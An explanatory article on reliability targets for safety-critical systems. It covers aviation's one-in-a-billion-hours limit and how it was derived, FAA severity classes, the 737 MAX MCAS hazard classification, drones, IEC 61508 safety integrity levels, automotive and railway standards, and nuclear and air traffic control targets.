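# Reliability targets for safety-critical systems and consumer software, and what they cost to meet

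## What does a reliability target say?

A reliability target is a limit on how often a system may fail. One of the strictest applies to an airliner's flight controls, where a failure that would destroy the aircraft may occur about once in a billion flight hours, or 10^-9 per hour. Developers of phone apps usually have no numerical target, and users reopen the app when it crashes. Engineers call software "best-effort" if it comes with no binding promise of how rarely it will fail. Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, puts the failure rate of best-effort systems at up to 10^-4 per hour, which is 100,000 times the airliner limit, and that of a rocket at around 10^-6. His figures are round orders of magnitude rather than measurements. He adds that development costs rise much faster than reliability does.

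### Counting failures

A target means little until somebody defines failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines it as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the cause of such a departure, and it can lie dormant for years. For example, a stray particle might turn a 0 into a 1 in a computer's memory, but if the program overwrites that bit before reading it, nothing outside the computer changes. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2019) points out that only a fraction of faults corrupt any data, and only some of the corrupted data alters what the system does. Failures are therefore rarer than faults, and a target limits only failures.

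How to count failures depends on what the system does. For systems such as flight controls, which continuously control something dangerous, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation.

An emergency shutdown system at a nuclear reactor is on standby nearly all the time, so its designers care about the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when needed. Multiplying this probability by the rate of emergencies gives the rate of emergencies without a shutdown. If a plant needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years and the system fails on one demand in a thousand, an emergency without a shutdown happens about once in 10,000 years, or roughly 10^-8 per hour. The plant reaches this very low accident rate with a shutdown system of fairly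 modest quality because an accident requires both an emergency and a failed shutdown.

The useful figure for a spacecraft, which has a natural mission time, is the probability of completing the mission without a failure. For a telephone switch or an airline's booking system, it is availability, the share of time the service works. Engineers count availability in nines. Three nines (99.9%) allows almost nine hours of outage a year, and four nines (99.99%) allows 53 minutes. Each further nine divides the allowance by ten. One of the key computers in the Advanced Automation System, an American air traffic control project, was allowed about three seconds of outage a year, which is seven nines. Avižienis and colleagues cite this as an unjustifiably high requirement and note that a new contract in 1994 relaxed it to five minutes a year, or about five nines.

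A system that fails often can still have high availability if it recovers quickly. An app that crashes once in 10,000 hours and takes ten seconds to reopen is available more than 99.9999% of the time. In an aircraft with the same availability, ten seconds without controls during landing could be fatal. Availability also doesn't show how outages are distributed. A service with 99.9% availability might stop once a year for most of a working day, or for one second every seventeen minutes. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that for air traffic control, the rare long outage is probably less dangerous than the frequent short ones.

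Even a rate per hour can mislead. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 guidance on airliner systems, engineers normally work out the chance of a failure on a typical flight and divide it by that flight's length. If the danger lies mostly in take-off and landing, a ten-hour flight will look ten times safer per hour than a one-hour flight that carries the same risk. Littlewood and Strigini therefore see a case for stating the requirement per flight.

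### From a rate to a probability

To turn a failure rate into the chance of a failure within a given time, engineers usually assume that the rate stays constant. NIST's *Exponential*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has the standard formula:

P(failure by time t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

Here λ is the failure rate per hour and t is the number of hours. When λt is much smaller than 1, the probability of failure is very nearly λt, so a system with a rate of 10^-6 per hour has about a one in a thousand chance of failing within 1,000 hours. The mean time to failure is 1/λ. In a large batch of identical parts, 63% will have failed by then, and half by about 0.69/λ, so the mean is not a guaranteed life, though it is easy to mistake for one.

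Assuming a constant failure rate is reasonable during the long middle stretch of a part's life, after early manufacturing defects have shown up and before wear sets in. It also suits failures triggered by cosmic rays, which arrive at a roughly constant rate. Outside those conditions, the formula can be badly wrong. A rate of 10^-9 per hour corresponds to one failure in about 114,000 years of running, but no computer will last that long. In practice, this rate means about one expected failure if 114,000 such computers run for one year in mid-life.

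The table applies the formula to the three rates that Sifakis mentions. The last column gives the expected number of failures in 100 million hours of operation.

| Failure rate per hour | Sifakis's example | Mean time to failure | Chance of failure in a year of continuous running | Expected failures in 10^8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | Best-effort system | About 14 months | 58% | 10,000 |
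| 10^-6 | Rocket | 114 years | 0.9% | 100 |
| 10^-9 | Aircraft | 114,000 years | About 1 in 114,000 | 0.1 |

Littlewood and Strigini consider a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years and put the chance of at least one failure, at a rate of 10^-9 per hour, at about 0.1. Their figure implies about 100 million flying hours in total, or nine hours a day for each aircraft. A target that leaves a one-in-ten chance of a given disaster over the fleet's lifetime does not seem excessive, particularly since, as they observe, each aircraft is likely to have many other systems whose failure would be as bad. At the best-effort rate of 10^-4 per hour, the same fleet would average about one failure a day for 30 years.

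### Random failures and design faults

This arithmetic works best for random hardware failures, which come from wear, breakage or radiation. An engineer can run thousands of identical parts, count the failures and divide by the total hours of operation. The same method doesn't work for software, which fails because of design faults rather than wear. A design fault is a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code. Every copy contains the same mistake and fails when the triggering conditions arise, so a thousand copies running on the same inputs would all fail together.

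Software can still have a failure rate if the conditions that trigger its faults occur more or less at random. But the rate applies to a particular use of the software, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that a figure from one environment does not apply to another. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused trouble only about once in 5,000 years of execution, or about 2 × 10^-8 times per hour. A tester has almost no chance of encountering such a fault, yet its rate is some twenty times too high for a failure that would destroy an airliner. Building the same function in hardware does not remove the difficulty, because a hardware design of similar complexity can contain similar mistakes.

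A random event and a design fault can combine, and they probably did on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue Airbus A320 in cruise pitched down without pilot command. The autopilot corrected the nose-down movement after four to five seconds, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, reports that 22 people had minor injuries. Airbus determined that a recent software release had left one of the flight-control computers vulnerable to bit flips. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that the company blamed "intense solar radiation" and warned that about 6,000 jets might need a fix. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an analysis from Belgium's solar data centre, gives a cosmic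 ray from beyond the solar system as the more likely cause, because no burst of solar particles was in progress that day.

Whatever its origin, the particle was a random event. Daniels suspects that particles flip bits in aircraft computers quite often at cruising altitude, and most designs cope. The vulnerability was a design fault, present in every aircraft with the new release, and Airbus addressed it by telling operators to go back to the previous one. Daniels guesses that the new release added a function that the computer's other channels did not cross-check, but the American investigation was still open in May 2026. If that is right, a calculation that assumed the cross-check would have produced the same reassuring number for both releases.

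A similar accident happened earlier, in 2008, when one of the three air data units on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, began to send false spikes in its readings. Because of a design limitation in the flight-control software, two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart could set off a dive, and more than 100 people were injured. The fault in the unit was rare and affected one aircraft, but the software limitation was common to the type.

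### Reliable systems that are unsafe, and the reverse

A system can also do exactly what its designers specified and cause a disaster. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft deployed its landing legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as expected. The programmers had instructions to treat such signals as a sign of touchdown, so the software shut off the descent engines while the craft was still in the air, and it crashed. No component had broken, and the software met its requirements. The same logic in a crewed lander would have killed the crew. Similarly, a chemical plant might make its product without interruption while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood.

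Leveson judges a component against its requirements, so she says the lander's software did not fail. Avižienis and colleagues judge a system by its purpose, so on their definition a service can comply with a faulty specification and still fail. The difference matters in practice because an engineer who counts only departures from the specification could truthfully report a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour for software that will crash the vehicle on every landing.

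The opposite case is a system that fails often but harmlessly, such as a railway signal that turns red whenever anything goes wrong inside it. If the signal fails once a month, its failure rate is about 1.4 × 10^-3 per hour, more than ten times worse than Sifakis's figure for best-effort systems. Trains stop and passengers arrive late, but nobody gets hurt. Engineers call such a system fail-safe. Making it more reliable would reduce delays without making passengers much safer, and might even do harm if the designers achieved it by letting trains run through doubtful signals.

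An aircraft in cruise has no equivalent of a red signal to fall back on. Its controls have to keep working until it lands, so losing them is itself the danger, and reliability and safety are nearly the same thing for flight controls. This is true of only a few other activities, and it is much of the reason the numbers in aviation are so small.

### The worse the harm, the rarer the failure

The rest of the explanation is the size of the harm. Across safety engineering, the worse a failure's consequences, the rarer it must be. On the FAA's scale, a failure that significantly reduces safety margins may occur at a rate of about 10^-5 per flight hour. The limit is about 10^-7 for a failure that could kill or seriously injure a small number of people, and 10^-9, or once in a billion hours, for one that would kill several, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The seat-back entertainment screens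 have no limit, provided that their faults cannot start a fire or otherwise endanger the aircraft, so they may fail as often as the airline will tolerate.

Avižienis and colleagues compare the harm a failure does with the benefit of the service. A minor failure does about as much harm as the service does good, whereas a catastrophic failure does harm that is orders of magnitude greater, or beyond comparison. When a phone app crashes, its user usually loses a few minutes of whatever the app was providing. The loss of an aircraft far outweighs the value of any passenger's journey.

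Applying the rule takes judgement, though, because somebody has to decide how bad a failure would be. Jenihhin and colleagues note that measuring how often a chip suffers a bit flip is objective, while assigning the consequence to a severity class is partly subjective. The procedure leaves engineers some room to argue for a less critical class. On the FAA's scale, that change can allow a potentially catastrophic failure to happen a hundred times as often.

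## Why are flight controls held to one failure in a billion hours?

The figure goes back to Concorde. When Britain's aviation regulator was setting standards for the supersonic airliner in the 1960s, it started from the accident record. An appendix to AC 25.1309-1B, in which the FAA recounts the reasoning, puts the rate at about one severe accident per million flight hours. The regulator roughly estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. It concluded that in a new design, all the systems together should cause no more than one severe accident in ten million hours:

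10^-6 × 1/10 = 10^-7 per hour

To check a design against this limit, engineers would have had to estimate the probability of every possible disaster and add the results. The regulator found that onerous and somewhat impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and it gave each of them an equal share:

10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per hour

A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it, such as the loss of all pitch control, regardless of which parts failed. The limit of one in a billion therefore applies to each such effect separately, and an aircraft has many of them. The limit also applies to systems other than flight controls, which fall under it because losing them would normally destroy the aircraft.

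The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the values ever since. The European Union's regulator, EASA, gives the same derivation in its guidance on the equivalent rule, which appears in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, but says explicitly that the hundred conditions were assumed "arbitrarily". The same word appears in *System Design and Analysis*, the earlier guidance from the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), which harmonised European rules before EASA existed. Both European texts also explain that 10^-7 was chosen because it seemed reasonable that systems on new aircraft should not cause serious accidents more often than existing systems did. The regulators took that existing rate as a ceiling and divided it by 100, without working out how much risk passengers would accept or what a life was worth.

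Rushby (2009) derives the same figure another way in *Software Verification and System Assurance*. US guidance defines a catastrophic failure condition as acceptable if nobody expects it to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby imagines a type with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10^7 hours in total. If each of ten subsystems has ten potentially catastrophic failures, and none of the hundred should happen in that time, the allowed rate for each failure is about 10^-9 per hour.

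This version is easier to remember, but the target it gives still leaves a disaster likely during the fleet's life. A hundred conditions at 10^-9 per hour each, over the 10^7 hours flown by the fleet of 100, make one expected disaster, so the chance of having none is only about 37%. Successful airliners sell in far larger numbers, and a fleet of 5,000 flying equally long lives would have about 50 expected disasters at the same rates. The definition holds up better for one condition at a time, since any particular condition has about a 1% chance of ever occurring in the fleet of 100. Both derivations assume a hundred conditions without giving evidence for that number.

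### The severity classes

The FAA allows less severe conditions to occur more often. The table gives the range of rates for each of the FAA's five severity classes. The last column applies the highest rate in each range to aircraft that fly 100,000 hours each, about the lifetime in Rushby's example.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Range of rates per flight hour | Regulators' term | Expected occurrences at the highest rate |
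|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10^-3 to 10^-5 | Probable | 100 in each aircraft's life |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10^-5 to 10^-7 | Remote | One in each aircraft's life |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10^-7 to 10^-9 | Extremely remote | One per 100 aircraft |
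| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 or less | Extremely improbable | One per 10,000 aircraft |

A rate below the range for its class is always acceptable. For minor conditions, the FAA doesn't ask for a calculation because it considers ordinary industry practice good enough.

The line between hazardous and catastrophic failures is a policy choice, and regulators have disagreed about it. Transport Canada wanted any death to count as catastrophic. The FAA refused in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that revised the American requirements, because the change would have departed from its own past practice, industry standards and the European definition. A failure that would kill one passenger can therefore count as hazardous and be allowed to happen a hundred times as often as one that would kill two.

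### Single failures, hidden failures and averages

A manufacturer can't meet the limit for catastrophic conditions with one part, however reliable. Both regulators require that no single failure lead to a catastrophic condition, and engineers must assume that any part may fail on any flight, however small the probability. This principle predates the numerical limit. The original Concorde standard set no rate for an individual catastrophic condition, because no single failure was supposed to be able to cause one. The FAA also counts as one failure any group of failures that the manufacturer can't show to be independent, such as two computers that fail when they lose a shared power supply. In practice, 10^-9 therefore applies to combinations of failures, so designers duplicate critical equipment.

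A narrow exception covers failures so implausible that any knowledgeable person would rule them out. The manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue for it, and a clean record is not enough. The JAA wrote that such experience "may be extensive, but it can never be enough". During the 2024 revision, Airbus, Bombardier and Transport Canada wanted a related rule on structural loads to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing agreed with the FAA that the rule should keep them, and it did.

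The limit is "on the order of" 10^-9, and the FAA accepts a calculated result up to three times higher, or more in particular cases, because component failure rates are seldom precise enough to justify a finer distinction. For major conditions, it accepts results up to twice the limit for that category.

The rate is also an average over all flights, so it can understate dangers confined to one part of a flight, such as take-off or landing. When a failure matters only in a particular phase, the FAA has engineers divide its probability for the whole flight by one hour, whatever the flight's actual length, so that long flights don't make the danger look smaller.

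Latent failures are harder to handle. If a backup fails silently, the aircraft flies one failure away from disaster until somebody finds the fault, even though the average risk across the fleet still looks very low. Engineers call the danger on those flights the specific risk. The FAA (2006) asked an industry working group to recommend a consistent way of handling it. The group reported in 2010, with seven dissenting opinions on latent failures. Europe put the recommendations into its rules in 2020, and the United States followed in 2024.

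Under the new rules, if two failures could together cause the loss of an aircraft and one of them is hidden, the manufacturer must first show that further protection is impractical. It must then limit each failure separately. If the hidden failure is present one-thousandth of the time, the second may occur at about 10^-6 per hour, since the product is 10^-9. The second failure may never occur at more than 10^-5 per hour, and at that rate the hidden failure may be present only one ten-thousandth of the time. On a flight that starts with the hidden failure, the risk can still be 10,000 times the average, but before these rules the risk on such a flight had no fixed limit.

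The FAA treats even a correct calculation as one piece of evidence alongside engineering judgement, and a result of 10^-9 does not suffice if experience shows that the failure can occur. The agency also says its figures "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". The British originally derived the figures from an accident rate, but the FAA's statement fairly describes how engineers use them, which is to decide how much protection each function needs.

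### Was a hundred a good guess?

One objection is that the hundred conditions were a guess about aircraft of the 1960s. The final rule of 2024 describes modern systems as much more integrated than those of 1970, when the FAA set its earlier criteria, and computers now perform many functions that older aircraft didn't have. If an airliner had a thousand catastrophic conditions, each at the limit, their combined rate would be 10^-6 per hour, the same as the rate of severe accidents from all causes that the British started with.

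Manufacturers generally treat their hazard assessments as proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check the count. The count also depends partly on how engineers divide up failure conditions. One team might list the loss of pitch control as one condition, while another lists it separately for take-off, cruise and landing. If each condition gets its own 10^-9, the second team's total allowance is three times as large for the same aircraft.

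The FAA introduced the numbers so that catastrophic accidents would not become more likely as aircraft gained critical systems. A fixed limit per failure condition doesn't guarantee that, because the permitted total grows with every condition added. Only a limit on the total would, and regulators gave up on one because nobody can compare the total with a target until engineers have analysed every system on the aircraft.

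In practice the effect seems to be small. The limit is a maximum, and designs that must survive any single failure can have failure rates well below it. A thousand failure conditions averaging 10^-11 per hour would add up to only 10^-8. If the world's airliners fly 60 million hours a year, the original budget of 10^-7 would permit six disasters a year from system failures, and the actual rate has been far lower. The FAA keeps the Concorde values because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. This record is good evidence for the whole scheme, including the ban on single failures, but weak evidence for the numerical limit by itself.

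The figure of a hundred failure conditions is hard to defend as an estimate, but getting it wrong by a factor of two or three would matter less than missing a condition. Integrating systems makes omissions more likely. The FAA warns that one fault can disturb several functions, and that effects which are minor or major separately may be catastrophic together. If engineers don't think of a combination, they won't calculate its probability or check it against the limit.

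### Putting a failure in its class

Engineers look for these conditions in a functional hazard assessment, which they begin before they know in detail how the finished system will work. They list what the aircraft and its systems have to do, and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. They consider the phase of flight, the weather, other failures with the same cause, and what the crew would notice and do. Then they choose a severity class, which sets the permitted rate and how rigorously they must develop the system.

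Take the system that detects and puts out fires in an airliner's cargo hold. A simplified assessment might go like this:

1. The system stops working, but there is no fire. Nobody is hurt, but the aircraft has lost a protection it may need. Where the system has no backup, the FAA says that any single failure that disables it should meet the criteria for a major condition, or about 10^-5 per hour.
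2. A fire breaks out while the system is dead. The likely result is the loss of the aircraft, so the combination is catastrophic and must stay at or below about 10^-9. If fires occurred at 10^-7 per hour and the system were dead one-thousandth of the time, the combined rate would be 10^-10, which would pass.
3. The system reports a fire that doesn't exist. The crew may divert to the nearest airport and land in a hurry. An assessor would have to judge whether the extra work and risk make this minor or major.

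The class depends on the effect of a failure, so the same equipment can appear in two or three classes. Whether the law requires the equipment does not matter. For example, airliners must carry position lights, though their failure may be only minor, while an autopilot that no rule requires may be able to cause a catastrophe.

The severity class also determines how closely a failure condition is examined. A minor condition usually needs only a review of the design and installation. For a major one, the manufacturer can often point to a similar system with a good service record. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally need a detailed analysis with calculated probabilities. An engineer who picks too low a class therefore relaxes the probability limit and also removes much of the work that might have exposed the mistake.

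### The 737 MAX

The hardest thing to judge is often what the pilots will do. A malfunction that would destroy the aircraft if the crew ignored it may be classified as no worse than "major" if they can easily stop it. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to pilot error. If the crew can recognise the problem and the remedy doesn't overload them, engineers may assume that they will always carry it out, even in a calculation that takes hardware failure probabilities to nine decimal places.

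In 2006 the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, warned that assessments of safety-critical systems left out some failures in the interaction between people and machines. Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

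Boeing's functional hazard assessment had classed unwanted activation of MCAS as major in normal flight. The board reported in September 2019 that the company had assumed pilots would recognise the movement, pull against it and promptly trim the aircraft back. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated the sensor fault that might cause the movement. On the accident flights, the false reading also set off a stall warning and made the instruments disagree, so the crews had to pick out one problem from several.

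The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to an unintended MCAS activation in about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing later raised the largest single stabiliser movement MCAS could make at low speed from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but left the system's hazard classification at "major".

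The design could rely on one sensor because Boeing had classed the failure as major. The ban on single points of failure applies only to catastrophic conditions. The limit for a major condition is about 10^-5 per hour, which a single good sensor may be able to meet. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, relying on one sensor would have been unacceptable, however reliable it was.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 fatal accidents over the life of a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft. If each aircraft flew 100,000 hours, that would be about 3 × 10^-8 fatal accidents per flight hour. This rate is about thirty times the limit for a catastrophic condition but hundreds of times below the limit for a major one, so the fleet could have met the major limit and still had a fatal accident every few years.

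Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in November 2020, makes MCAS compare readings from both sensors and stay off if they disagree. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. In line with that law, the FAA's 2024 guidance emphasises clearly documenting failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

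Under the current guidance, manufacturers should verify that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can be expected to act correctly and in time. Manufacturers should also work out what happens if the crew respond late or not at all, and consult pilots and human factors specialists. Crew action may lower the class of a failure in some cases, but it should not replace sound design. These changes address the reasoning that failed on the MAX, but the FAA still has no way to assign pilots a failure rate, and the guidance describes one acceptable method rather than a legal obligation.

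### Small aeroplanes, air taxis and drones

Smaller aircraft have looser limits, which the FAA derived in much the same way. In AC 23.1309-1E, its 2011 guidance for small aeroplanes, it started from about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours for light single-engine aircraft flying in poor visibility. It again attributed a tenth of these accidents to systems, which gave 10^-5 per hour. It then assumed, again arbitrarily, that a light aeroplane has ten catastrophic failure conditions instead of a hundred. This gave a limit of 10^-6 per hour for each condition, a thousand times looser than the limit for airliners.

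The limits tighten as aeroplanes get larger:

| Small aeroplane | Limit for each catastrophic condition, per flight hour |
|---|---|
| One piston engine, up to 6,000 lb (2.7 tonnes) | 10^-6 |
| Several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 lb | 10^-7 |
| Over 6,000 lb | 10^-8 |
| Commuter aircraft with up to 19 passenger seats | 10^-9 |

The case for looser limits rests partly on cost. Most light-aircraft accidents have little to do with failed electronics, and a modern display or autopilot can prevent some of them. If certification to airliner standards makes such equipment too expensive for owners, the stricter rule may lead to more deaths.

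Since 2017 the American and European rules for small aeroplanes have used the terms "remote" and "extremely improbable" without numbers, leaving those to guidance and industry standards. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Normal-Category Aeroplanes (CS-23)* (2026) contain the sixth amendment of the European version. One industry standard, F3230 from the standards body ASTM, sorts aeroplanes by technical design and certification level. It counts the death or incapacitation of one flight crew member as catastrophic, which makes sense for aircraft that often have a single pilot.

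Air taxis, the small electric aircraft that take off vertically, carry only a few people, but EASA holds some of them to the same limit as airliners. Under the special condition it wrote in 2019 and revised in 2024, an air taxi that carries paying passengers or flies over crowded areas has to meet 10^-9. For other uses, the limit depends on the number of passengers: 10^-9 for seven to nine, 10^-8 for two to six, and 10^-7 for one or none. A four-passenger air taxi may therefore face a limit ten times stricter when it flies over a city for hire than when its owner flies it over farmland. The FAA first set criteria for individual air taxi models, then published general certification guidance in July 2025.

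A drone has nobody on board, so losing one is a disaster only if it hits someone. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment, the method European regulators use for medium-risk flights, has a target of no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours. If an operator loses control of a drone once in 10,000 hours, and one crash in a hundred kills somebody, the rate is one death per million hours, which just meets the target. Over empty land a crash is much less likely to kill anyone, so the operator can lose control more often. EASA adopted version 2.5 of the method in 2025. Depending on the risk of the operation, the acceptable rate of losing control ranges from around once in ten hours to once in a million.

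## How do other industries set their targets?

Aviation regulators publish limits, and manufacturers design to meet them. In most other industries, engineers work out a limit for each hazard, starting from the harm it could do and how often it would happen without protection. The usual method comes from IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. Process plants, railways and carmakers use standards adapted from it. The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, is still current, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date of the third.

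### From tolerable risk to a safety integrity level

The method deals with one safety function at a time. A safety function is an action that keeps a hazard under control, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. Suppose a chemical plant has a vessel that could burst and kill the people near it. The engineers would go through four steps:

1. They decide what risk is tolerable. The company might want no worker to have more than a one in 10,000 chance a year of dying in an accident at the plant. If a worker faces ten hazards like this one, each can have a tenth of the total. The vessel may then burst once in 100,000 years, or 10^-5 per year, on the cautious assumption that the worker is always standing close enough to die.
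2. They estimate the risk without protection. Faulty controls, blocked pipes and operators' mistakes might push the pressure too high about once in ten years, or 10^-1 per year.
3. They divide one by the other. Since 10^-1 ÷ 10^-5 = 10,000, the protection may fail on only one demand in 10,000.
4. They share this reduction among the protective measures. If a mechanical relief valve fails to open on one demand in 50, the electronic shutdown system has to supply the remaining factor of 10,000 ÷ 50 = 200. It may fail on one demand in 200, which is a probability of failure on demand of 5 × 10^-3.

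The engineers then look up the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. IEC 61508 has one table for functions that act only on rare demands and another for functions in frequent or continuous use. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the ranges of both, which appear side by side here:

| SIL | Rare demands: probability of failure on demand | Upper end of that range | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Upper end of that range |
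|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | One demand in 10 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | Once in 11 years |
| 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | One demand in 100 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | Once in 114 years |
| 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | One demand in 1,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | Once in 1,140 years |
| 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | One demand in 10,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | Once in 11,400 years |

The shutdown system in the example needs SIL 2. Without the relief valve, it would have to reach 10^-4 alone, which is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Under IEC 61511, the process-plant version of the standard, engineers should avoid relying on a SIL 4 function wherever practicable, so they would normally add another kind of protection or change the process.

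The answer depends heavily on the estimate in step 2. If the pressure got too high once a year instead of once in ten years, the same shutdown system would need SIL 3. Engineers could easily be wrong by that much for a new plant, because it has no records of its own. Step 4 also assumes that the relief valve and the electronics fail independently. If the same sludge can block both the valve and the pipe to the pressure sensor, multiplying their failure probabilities gives a result that is far too low.

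A SIL sets a numerical target and also determines how rigorously engineers must design and check the function. The calculation in the example covers only random hardware failures, but a mistake in the shutdown logic could make the system fail every time it is needed.

### Why the two tables must not be mixed

The dividing line between the tables is one demand a year, as in a manual from Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors. At that rate, the tables roughly agree. If a function has one demand a year and fails on one demand in 10,000, it fails dangerously once in 10,000 years. With 8,760 hours in a year, that is about 10^-8 failures per hour, so the function is on the border of SIL 4 in both tables.

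At other demand rates they can give very different results. A driver might press the brake pedal 50,000 times a year. Brakes that failed on one press in 20,000 would qualify for SIL 4 in the column for rare demands, but they would fail two or three times a year.

Testing also affects the two kinds of function differently. A fault in a standby system stays hidden until the next test or the next emergency. If such faults occur at a constant rate λ and engineers test the system at intervals of T hours, a fault has on average been present for half the interval when they find it. This gives a standard approximation for a single channel:

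probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

A device that fails dangerously at a rate of 2 × 10^-6 per hour has a probability of failure on demand of about 9 × 10^-3 if it is tested once a year, which is in the SIL 2 range. If it is tested monthly, the probability is about 7 × 10^-4, in the SIL 3 range. If the same device controls something dangerous continuously, a failure causes trouble before anyone can test for it, so its SIL depends only on the hourly rate, which is in the SIL 1 range. A buyer therefore learns little from the label "SIL 3 device" without also knowing how the device will be used and how often it will be tested.

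### Cars and trains

Carmakers use ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (E0 to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver to avoid harm (C0 to C3). The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. If no rating is zero, engineers can add the three numbers to find the level. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

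Steering that locks at speed could kill (S3), the car is often moving fast enough for that to happen (E4), and few drivers could do anything about it (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the hazard gets ASIL D. If at least 99% of drivers could keep control, the controllability rating would drop to C1 and the level to ASIL B. Airliner designers may assume that pilots always carry out a simple remedy, but carmakers have to allow for some drivers failing and judge how many, usually without much data.

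For each safety goal rated ASIL D, such as "the steering must not lock", ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than 10^-8 violations per hour of operation from random hardware failures. The limit for ASIL B and C is 10^-7, and ASIL A has none. Under the standard, these values are for comparing a new design with existing ones and have no absolute significance. They do not cover software faults.

Railway engineers start with a tolerable hazard rate, the number of times per hour that a dangerous situation may arise. The European Train Control System, a signalling system, may let a train go further or faster than is safe at most 2 × 10^-9 times per hour for each train. Engineers divide this rate among the equipment on the train, the equipment beside the track and the radio link, then find the SIL of each function from the hourly table. EN 50129, the European standard for railway signalling, has no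 table for rare demands.

In 2015, the European Union also added general targets to its regulation on railway risk assessment. A failure that could directly cause an accident with many deaths may occur at most 10^-9 times per operating hour. The limit is 10^-7 if the failure would affect very few people but could kill at least one. These limits are close to the aviation figures, and a company that shows it meets them does not have to reduce the risk further.

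### Reactors, air traffic control and medical devices

Nuclear engineers start with a target for the whole plant. The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year in which a reactor's fuel overheats enough to be severely damaged. In 1999 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency proposed a target of 10^-4 per year for existing reactors and 10^-5 for new ones. Engineers estimate how often each possible sequence of failures would damage the core, add the results, and set requirements for individual systems that keep the total low enough. At Sizewell B, a British plant that began operating in 1995, the original requirement for the computer-based shutdown system was a failure probability of 10^-4 per demand. The plant has a second shutdown system that doesn't use computers.

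The nuclear power industry's record is worse than its target. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have suffered severe core damage. That is a rate of 2.5 × 10^-4 per reactor-year. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only five accidents, and many reactors have improved since. Three of the five accidents followed a single tsunami. A calculation that treated those reactors as independent would have put the chance of losing all three close to zero.

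Air traffic control has usually measured availability. The Advanced Automation System's limit of three seconds of outage a year was an extreme case. The FAA has traditionally required 99.999% availability for services that controllers need to keep aircraft apart, 99.9% for services that make their work easier, and 99%, which allows nearly four days of outage a year, for routine ones. Availability doesn't measure whether information is correct, so a radar display that shows an aircraft five miles from its true position still counts as available. In 2001 Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, added a limit on accidents, allowing air traffic management to contribute directly to no more than 1.55 × 10^-8 per flight hour.

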